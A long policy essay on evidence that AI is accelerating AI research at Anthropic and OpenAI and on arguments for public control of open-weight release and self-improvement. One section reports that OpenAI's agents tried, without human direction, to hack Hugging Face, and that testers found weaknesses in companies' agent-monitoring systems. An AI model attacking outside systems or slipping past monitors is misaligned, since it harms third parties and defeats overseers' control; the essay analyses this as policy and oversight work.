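Neither figure measures research progress. A long program isn't necessarily better than a short one, and Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* adds that AI-written code is generally sloppier and less reliable, and that often nobody fully understands how it works. It also says these problems matter less in AI research than elsewhere, because researchers usually run experiments in fairly small, self-contained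 projects.

Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make the company as well off as if it had no AI assistance but its technical staff could work four hours for every hour that passed. Redwood considered this very unlikely. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than the poll suggested.

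There is good reason to distrust such estimates. METR (2026) recounts a trial in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, and the developers greatly overestimated how much the tools had helped. METR's newer data point to a real speed-up, but the original trial's method has become unreliable.

Tests with a fixed goal are closer to research. In one, Anthropic asks its models to speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These speed-ups depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

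The April study of whether a weak model can supervise a strong one involved more open-ended work. The aim was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. Claude-powered agents closed 97 percent, using 800 cumulative hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. However, the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and the problem had an unusually clear measure of success.

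Later data from Anthropic have led some observers to ask when AI will lead the research rather than just carry it out. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the current trend continues, but progress could slow once choosing the right problem becomes the main difficulty.

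### METR's assessment of Anthropic's overall pace

In a study published on 5 November 2026, METR tried to measure how much the models were improving rather than how active the staff were. It used AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks, and compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

According to Bot Mutiny, AECI scores were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR combined this with evidence it could not publish and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani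 (2026), describes this as two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

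METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Most of the evidence for the 80 percent estimate is secret, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the part of the finding most relevant to self-improvement.

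The study also covers only well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work could be slower. METR reported that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it could soon do so.

Anthropic's own public estimate was lower. Its August report described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace of research. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a confidential version was less certain. It put the central estimate just below a factor of two and called it plausible that the company had exceeded that. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The small difference between "less than two" and "about two" matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as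 a threshold. METR found that the public report had understated the acceleration overall. METR (2026) had also thought that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

Cotra argues that if overall progress doubles in speed, researchers' work must have sped up by much more. Training compute kept growing at the same rate, so better methods must account for all the extra progress. If methods had provided two-thirds of earlier progress, they would now have to improve 2.5 times as fast, and if they had provided half, three times as fast. She uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty. Researchers' labour is only one of the inputs to better methods. If experiment compute matters equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, which gives four to nine times. Cotra raises this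 to about ten because the easier ideas are also running out faster.

A tenfold speed-up in this sense would be as if each researcher lived through ten working days for every day outside, which is different from having ten times the staff. Anthropic employees have informally reported about twelvefold gains, which fits, but such self-reports have a poor record of accuracy. She describes her estimate as very uncertain, and it changes a great deal if labour and compute don't matter equally.

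### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement, its internal record of loss from pretraining. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist released the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), partly so that developers could use loss in shared safety standards.

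The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

This does not mean that OpenAI's models are gaining ability seven times as fast, because the same drop in loss does not always bring the same gain in ability. Small differences in loss can matter a lot. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. At the recent rate, loss would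 fall from 0.76 to that range in about half a year.

Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. The main omission is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces what works. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

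In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that capability scores among open models with the same pretraining loss rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov was unsure whether the result would apply to closed models. If it does, a loss curve misses about half of the improvement in capability, which matters for proposals to use loss to limit the pace of AI development.

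The capability indexes don't show the same sharp break as OpenAI's loss data. To explain the difference, METR hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, so a model with better predictions may not gain as much from it (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

The loss data don't show that AI caused the improvement. gw proposes a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. The company could then have applied a backlog of human ideas and unused computing power, which would make loss fall steeply for a while without any feedback loop. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but the explanation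 fits the timing well, and loss figures alone can't rule it out.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics doubt that the tests can measure such fast progress. METR's test of how long a task a model can complete works only if some of the tasks are too hard for the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones early in 2026, nobody could say how much better it was than its predecessors. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. METR has since published a broader set of results, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the relevant abilities are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. This difficulty makes estimates less certain, but it is as much a reason to worry that the tests miss progress as that they exaggerate it.

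Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating also depends on the test. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures, around the time developers began training models to reason at length. On the fourth, which showed no acceleration, models had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. Models may therefore be improving faster mainly at the kinds of work companies train them for. That would still matter for self-improvement, because much of AI research consists of writing code, running it and checking a score.

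Another objection is that Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos and has otherwise progressed at its old rate. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could have argued this. But he says that the data from Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit this explanation, and that including recent internal releases raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. This is a good reply to the objection, but it doesn't establish that the acceleration is compounding, because one year of data can't easily distinguish a faster steady pace from one that keeps increasing.

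Opinion on the cause has changed during the year. In the spring, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI assistance was probably not enough to explain Mythos. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either, which makes its conclusion more persuasive. The result is also hard to dismiss as company hype, because METR found that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration.

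The deepest disagreement is over research judgement. If progress depends on a few brilliant ideas, AI that only carries out experiments will soon be limited by the people directing it. Anthropic replies that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI does well. Even if AI's judgement doesn't improve, each person could still direct more AI work.

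That reply is a reason to expect faster research, but not necessarily recursive self-improvement. People would still set the direction, and the pace would depend on how many projects they could direct well. Anthropic acknowledges that progress could level off for lack of chips, electricity or a new idea, though it considers this unlikely. Cotra and Mowshowitz both note that a naive extrapolation would instead lead to superintelligence or full self-improvement within about a year. That would require the speed-up to keep compounding despite all the constraints described above. There is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic is working faster, but much weaker evidence that its pace will keep increasing.

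### The Hugging Face incident

According to METR's *Updates*, OpenAI's agents tried to hack into Hugging Face in July 2026 without human direction. METR then investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, and its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about the incident to the US Senate in September.

The incident, in which a leading developer's agents targeted an outside company, changed opinion because it was a real case of something people had mostly discussed as a forecast. Concern about AI escaping human control was growing by 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow down. He wrote that AI's increasing ability to build the next generation of AI was the main driver of recent progress, and warned that it could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

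This kind of failure matters more when a company automates its research, because the company then gives many agents access to its code and computers and has fewer people watching each one. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this. A similar METR exercise at Anthropic in March had also found weaknesses.

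Cotra nevertheless considers METR's findings on acceleration much bigger news about AI risk than the attack, and there is a good case for that view. OpenAI could investigate the attack and repair its monitoring afterwards, but if research keeps speeding up, developers will have less and less time to find such weaknesses before the next generation of models arrives.

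## Arguments for and against taking the decisions out of company hands

Most arguments about who should make these decisions predate AI. An argument that works for one decision can fail for the other, because a company can't undo an open release but can usually still stop automating its research.

### A say for the people at risk

A company's decision can put outsiders in serious danger that they haven't agreed to and can't avoid. The moral case for public control is that people should have a say in decisions that endanger them in this way, so the company shouldn't decide alone. Even the chief executive of Anthropic, an AI developer, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" (Amodei, 2026).

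The principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them is too broad as it stands. Aircraft makers also endanger strangers, but the public has its say through laws that officials apply, rather than by voting on each new aircraft. The argument therefore supports rules from an accountable public body more than a referendum on every model. It also gives a say to people who would benefit, such as a patient waiting for a drug that faster research might find. Because the harm could cross borders, a decision by the US Congress would leave most of the people affected without a vote.

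Opponents reply that the law already protects outsiders, who can sue if a product harms them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science and technology advisers, prefers product liability to a system of approvals. The EU's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability leaves the decision with the company and gives it a reason to be careful. But it deters poorly when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. With open weights, a court would also have to decide how far the original developer is responsible for a copy that somebody else altered.

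The argument for taking the decision out of company hands is strong for open release, because release exposes people to its risks immediately and permanently. Self-improvement could do even greater harm if people lost control of AI systems, but outsiders have a harder time influencing it because they may not know that a company is making a decision.

### The penalty for caution

A company that spends longer on safety launches later and may lose customers and investors to faster rivals. Its delay does not make those rivals' models any safer. Even a company that wants to slow down therefore has a reason not to, and a rule that binds all its competitors would remove that reason.

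The evidence for this is mixed. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for limits on their own industry on 30 November 2026. Companies seldom do that, and it is what we would expect if the argument were right. But Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, although no law required it to. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 of its staff were moving to safety work. So competition doesn't rule out caution, although six weeks is a mild test for a company near the front. A longer delay, or one by a company already behind, would be stronger evidence.

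Amodei thinks competition can also reward companies for being careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and it is more plausible for practices that take little effort than for those that mean giving up months of progress.

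Sacks thinks companies should slow down on their own if they need to. In a Bloomberg interview covered in Chinese by 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he called product safety a basic obligation and objected to companies asking for exemptions from competition law in return. His objection to that trade is fair, but it doesn't explain why a company would stay slow while its rivals sped up.

Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, distrusts the companies for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that it did not make him delay Anthropic's planned share sale, and that his proposals all benefit the company. Karpf especially doubts that a company could be restrained by embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside it with access like an employee's. Banks have such supervisors because governments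 require them and can impose heavy fines. At an AI company, the evaluators would either be paid industry salaries by people invested in the company or earn a fraction of what their colleagues make, in which case many would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. This is a good objection to voluntary oversight, but it doesn't apply to evaluators with public salaries and legal powers.

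Competition is a stronger reason for public rules on self-improvement than on release. The first company to automate its research may gain a lead that keeps growing, so companies that hold back risk falling further behind. A company that sells access to a leading closed model usually protects its income by withholding the weights. Competition mainly pushes challengers such as Moonshot to publish, because open weights attract users and let other firms run the model on their own hardware.

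### The unilateralist's curse

Even if all companies cared only about the common good, they could still make too many dangerous releases. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, the philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that when each of several parties can take a step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, thought a few would do little harm and imported one or two dozen, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

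Suppose that ten developers could each publish an equally dangerous model, and that each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

If ten developers decide independently and each is right nine times out of ten, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one makes the wrong decision. Under majority rule, at least six would have to be wrong together, and the chance of that is about 0.015 percent.

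The table compares this with other rules. The middle column of results assumes that the developers share some errors. There is a 5 percent chance that something misleads all ten at once, such as a flawed test they all use, but each developer's total chance of error is still 10 percent. The last column assumes that each developer also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous.

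| Rule | Dangerous model published, independent errors | Dangerous model published, partly shared errors | Safe model blocked, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one developer may publish | 65% | 45% | 1 in 10 billion |
| One named developer decides for all | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Six of the ten must agree | 0.015% | 5% | 0.16% |
| All ten must agree | 1 in 10 billion | 5% | 65% |

Shared errors make majority rule more than 300 times as likely to fail. If the developers shared all their errors, the dangerous model would be released 10 percent of the time under every rule in the table, the same as if one developer decided alone. Real developers share many errors because they use similar tests and compare each new model with the last one anyone published. A vote among them would therefore fail much more often than 0.015 percent of the time. Examiners who use different methods and have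 no product to sell would add more protection than an eleventh developer.

Giving every party a veto leads to the opposite mistake, withholding safe models. If errors are independent, a dangerous model is almost never released, but a single overcautious party can block a safe one, which happens 65 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. A veto makes sense only if wrongly releasing a model is far worse than wrongly withholding it.

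The chance of error also depends on how bad the outcome would be. In the philosophers' model, each party's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error. If the action is harmful by one standard deviation of that error, each party has a 16 percent chance of thinking it beneficial, and the chance that at least one of four parties acts is about 50 percent. At three standard deviations, the chance that at least one of ten parties acts is only about 1.3 percent. The curse is therefore worst for moderately harmful actions. This is only partly reassuring about AI, because nobody knows how large developers' errors are, and they could be very large for an unfamiliar danger.

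Unilateral action has also done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, presumably against the judgement of most people who had access to them. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends such action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that outsiders might well have voted for Ellsberg's leak. The second reply supports giving people besides the developers a say. Another reason they give for this is that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who never built the capability because they thought it too dangerous.

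The unilateralist's curse applies closely to open release, because one developer can publish a model and nobody can reverse it. The curse is milder for self-improvement, because a company that notices a problem in time can stop, unless people have already lost control. A joint pause is more like the veto case, because it needs every developer to take part and one unwilling developer can defeat it.

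### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the officials who should regulate it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major long-distance airline in 40 years.

The largest AI developers understand the technology best, so they would help write the rules. They could also afford compliance more easily. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take 0.05 percent of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 25 percent at a start-up with $20 million. Rules meant to restrain the largest developers could therefore protect them from competition.

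Sacks made this charge against Amodei's plan for federal legislation on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he objected to a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, a count of the calculations used to train a model. Leading models use about 100 times as many, so the rules could reach much smaller developers.

Sacks's objection about cost is largely about where the threshold is set. In October, he wrote of a bill drafted by Anthropic that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has also supported audits by genuinely independent firms. A higher threshold would address much of his objection, but it would exempt some models that people can download and strip of safeguards. The exempt models will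 also become more capable as training methods improve.

The worry about who writes the rules is harder to answer, and people who want regulation share it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Regulatory capture is bad because companies' interests replace the public's, but without regulation those interests already decide the matter. A captured regulator is worse than none mainly when it can keep competitors out, as the aeronautics board did. A regulator has less opportunity to do that if it may consider only whether a model is safe, not whether the market needs another developer.

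Jake Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, expects the leading companies to capture every such scheme because they would write it and each incident would add another rule. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) instead proposes a law requiring open weights for any model a company offers to the public. He thinks this would slow frontier development, presumably because a company could no longer keep the profits from an expensive model to itself. The rule is simple and would be hard to bend in a large company's favour. But it would force Anthropic to publish the weights of Fable, and others could then remove the safeguards against hacking and biological misuse. It also exempts internal models, so a company could avoid publishing its best model by using it only for its own research. The law might therefore encourage the secretive self-improvement that most worries supporters of public control.

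Regulatory capture poses different risks for decisions on open release and on self-improvement. Strict release rules could hurt small developers and favour closed companies, which can comply more easily because they keep control of their models. Compliance costs matter less for rules on self-improvement, because few small firms can afford frontier research. The greater danger with these rules is that almost nobody outside the largest companies could tell whether a rule was too weak.

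### Concentration of power

If advanced AI gives great power to whoever controls it, a licensing system could leave that power with the state and a few approved companies. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of a "digital feudalism" in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to rent essential tools from a handful of firms.

Governments may be even more dangerous than companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that an automated drone army would obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse, and that AI surveillance could work out citizens' private thoughts from widely available data. He would still let governments block dangerous models, but with protection against political favouritism. Recent events give some reason for that concern. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI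 regulation* that in June 2026, AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation called his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed.

However, leaving the decisions with companies doesn't spread power very widely either. In the Bloomberg interview, Sacks himself called the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. Open weights reduce dependence on those companies for existing models, but few organisations can afford to train the next one. Also, an agency that can only block releases doesn't gain the authority to use the models, for example to run a drone army, though it could still help its friends by blocking their rivals. Narrow legal grounds for blocking a release, and review by courts, would make such favouritism harder.

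Self-improvement makes the fear of concentrated power a reason for public control. If one company's systems built better successors much faster than anyone else's, the company could become more powerful than its regulator. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but it also asks for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The two positions are compatible because competition restrains a company only while its rivals can keep up.

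### What officials know and how fast they act

A company knows more about its own model than any official does. Amodei supports regulation but says that regulators often lack the facts they need to weigh complicated trade-offs, a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. The Collingridge dilemma is that people can't easily foresee a technology's effects until those effects have become hard to change. Congress may also take several years to act, and AI can change completely in that time. Officials might therefore forbid the wrong things or act too late.

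Governments know less about the models than companies do, partly because companies control the evidence. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A legal duty to disclose would narrow the gap. Governments can also hire people who understand the models, as the UK did for its AI Security Institute. Lawmakers can leave the judging of each model to an agency and let it update the technical tests.

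Slow officials keep useful products from people if companies need permission first, and leave dangerous activity in place if they don't.

Officials' lack of knowledge is manageable for open release if they learn enough before publication, because they can test the finished model. They have more chance to learn about self-improvement while the company can still stop, but the evidence is scattered through the company's daily work. METR found much of this evidence ambiguous even from inside Anthropic.

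### The freedom to publish

Free societies usually let people publish information and make general-purpose tools unless someone can show a good reason to stop them. A commentary in AI Frontiers applies this principle to open-weight models, arguing that governments should restrict a model only when they have confident evidence of an unacceptable risk and no less burdensome way to reduce it. On this view, people shouldn't accept limits on AI over unproven dangers, just as they wouldn't accept such limits on speech or electricity.

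The August 2025 commentary also included the claim that even the best models gave attackers only "negligible advantages". That claim is now out of date for hacking, since an open model has completed simulated attacks on whole networks. The principle doesn't depend on it, but works less well for irreversible decisions. Because a government can lift a mistaken delay but can't undo a mistaken permission, it is justified in asking for less evidence before a short delay than before a permanent ban. Even a short delay has drawbacks, though, and governments sometimes keep temporary restrictions long after the reason for them has gone.

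AI Frontiers would accept a rule requiring developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the results with government institutes and give a written account of their decision. Amodei also wants evaluation, but the two disagree about whether a public authority should be able to stop the release if the results are bad.

The freedom to publish doesn't cover self-improvement, because a company that uses AI in its own research isn't publishing anything. The company could appeal to the freedom to do research, but scientists have accepted limits on that freedom before. In 1974, American microbiologists suspended work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. The scientists chose to pause, and rival companies with billions of dollars at stake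 would probably have found that harder to agree on.

### Two meanings of "democratising" AI

Both sides describe their position as democratic. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that people use "democratising AI" to mean wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of its profits, or public control over decisions about it. In the dispute over open weights, it usually means either making the model available to everyone or letting the public help decide what is done with it.

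By "democratising" AI, supporters of open release mean widening access to it. Stability AI, which published the image generator Stable Diffusion, used the motto "AI by the people, for the people". Emad Mostaque, then its chief executive, argued that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam. Researchers often use the word this way too. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) finds that papers on democratising AI mostly aim at wider access and use, although three-quarters of them never state a goal.

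Supporters of public control want the public to have a say in decisions about AI. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Democratic AI is Possible* that democratising AI requires democratic governance, especially for decisions that affect society as a whole.

Giving everyone access to AI models can conflict with letting the public decide which models are released. If most people want a dangerous model kept closed, publishing it anyway would give everyone access but override their decision. Seger and colleagues point out that people can share a model's benefits without having the model. For example, an AI system for discovering drugs is useful to relatively few researchers but could also help someone design a chemical weapon. A small group could use it under supervision and make the resulting medicines available to everyone.

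That works for medicines, but not for a bank or a country that needs its own copy of the model. A majority could also vote to withhold a tool that a minority badly needs. Access lets people use the model whatever the majority thinks, which is a democratic value even when it conflicts with a vote. Access does much less to address self-improvement, because downloading a finished model gives nobody a say in how its developer builds the next one.

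## How the public could decide, and what has been tried

The public's say in a decision can range from answering a poll to voting on a law. So far, governments and companies have mostly asked citizens for their views on AI and then made the decisions themselves.

### Opinion polls

Pollsters usually question a representative sample of one or two thousand people. Respondents get little background information, never hear anyone challenge it, and answer within minutes. Nobody has to act on the results.

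In a 2023 poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group, YouGov asked 1,128 people about open release. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) reproduces the question. Respondents read that supporters want to spread the power and benefits of AI among the masses, and that opponents fear "bad actors" could use the models to build biological weapons or spread propaganda. The question ended with "Should we open-source powerful AI models?" 23 percent said yes, 47 percent said no and 30 percent didn't know.

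The wording probably affected these answers. It set a specific fear against an abstract benefit, without giving a concrete example such as a hospital being able to keep its records in-house. It also described open models as those with public code, although the dispute is mainly about weights. The large undecided share is less surprising, since Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that up to about a fifth of people say they are unsure on some of Pew's AI questions.

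Polls tend to ask about self-improvement as part of a broader question. Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports a February poll of 1,004 likely voters by the institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. In the poll, 76 percent agreed that nobody should design AI to copy itself, "autonomously self-improve", prevent people from shutting it down or control weapons of mass destruction. Someone who cared only about the weapons would probably have agreed too, so the figure can't show how many people oppose automated AI research.

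Polls on the pace of AI development are more common, and their results depend heavily on the options they offer. The table compares two polls by the Future of Life Institute with two by independent pollsters. The earliest of the four is the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The independent polls are a survey by the AP-NORC research centre, reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

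| Poll of Americans | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Do you support an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe? | 64% support it |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Should the law prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and the public strongly supports it? | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
| Labow, September 2026 | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, about 25% right |
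| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Which of four options on pace is closest to your view? | 30% stop powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, 47% slow down |

Support for stopping AI development was about half as large when people could choose to slow it instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. People tend to express more support when asked about a single proposal. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) describes majority support for a bill in Congress that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

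The evidence that people distrust the companies is firmer. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 percent wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. This is good evidence that most Americans don't want the companies to decide alone, but a regulator couldn't use it to choose which models to block.

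### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The supporters named by Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, come from very different political camps. The institute gives the number of signatures as 71,390 on the statement's site but 134,015 in its list of open letters.

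Three days before the statement, the institute published *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), for which the polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults. Before answering, respondents read descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. The description of superhuman AI included "improving their own capabilities and designing even better AI systems". Respondents also read that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, and that proponents expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

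In the survey, 59 percent said that systems "improving without human permission" were a good reason not to develop expert-level AI. This was the lowest figure for any of the six risks listed.

Only 16 percent were "bought in" to superhuman AI, meaning that they wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Another 64 percent were not bought in. Of all respondents, about 30 percent thought nobody should ever develop it, and about 34 percent would accept it once developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. If scientists reached a consensus, those 34 percent and the 16 percent already in favour would make up half the population. The statement doesn't specify whether half would be enough, which countries would count or who would measure support.

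Answers to other questions suggest that people hold these views loosely. Respondents could support several approaches at once. An immediate pause had 64 percent support and regulating AI "like software" had more, so at least 28 percent must have supported both. When asked who should decide how to develop advanced AI, people most often chose international scientific organisations and national regulators, while AI companies came fourth. Many people may therefore want a trustworthy body to decide for them, rather than a vote on each question.

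### The NTIA consultation on open weights

In an official consultation, people can answer in their own words and at any length. But the only people who take part are those who hear about it and have the time, and officials often don't have to follow their advice.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a public consultation specifically on open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on technology policy, ran it. The Department of Commerce's *NTIA Solicits Comments on Open-Weight AI Models* announced the 30-day comment period in February 2024. NTIA gave the public definitions, some background and 52 questions. Many people answered only one or two questions, and a few sent tweets or artwork.

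Aaronson counted 326 distinct comments after removing duplicates. Individuals wrote 74 percent of them, companies 9 percent, research groups and think tanks 8 percent, non-profits 5 percent and trade associations 3 percent. About a third of the individuals were anonymous. Most of those who identified themselves had a direct stake, for example as computer scientists or artists, and very few wrote simply as consumers.

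Dean Ball used AI models to analyse the comments for *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, an article in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The AI estimated that about 80 percent of the comments favoured open models. Ball, who had sent in a comment himself, thought the true figure was nearer 70 percent but didn't check it by hand. Supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union and the US Chamber of Commerce, which often disagree. Almost all the organisations that wanted a ban or severe restrictions were non-profits concerned with AI safety.

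At least 70 percent of NTIA's commenters favoured open models, while only 23 percent of people in YouGov's poll about six months earlier wanted to open-source powerful ones. The two groups answered different questions and were made up of different kinds of people. The commenters knew more about open models and had more to lose from restrictions. YouGov's respondents were closer to a cross-section of the public, but many had probably never thought about the question before. A government could cite either result as the will of the people, but neither is good enough evidence for that claim.

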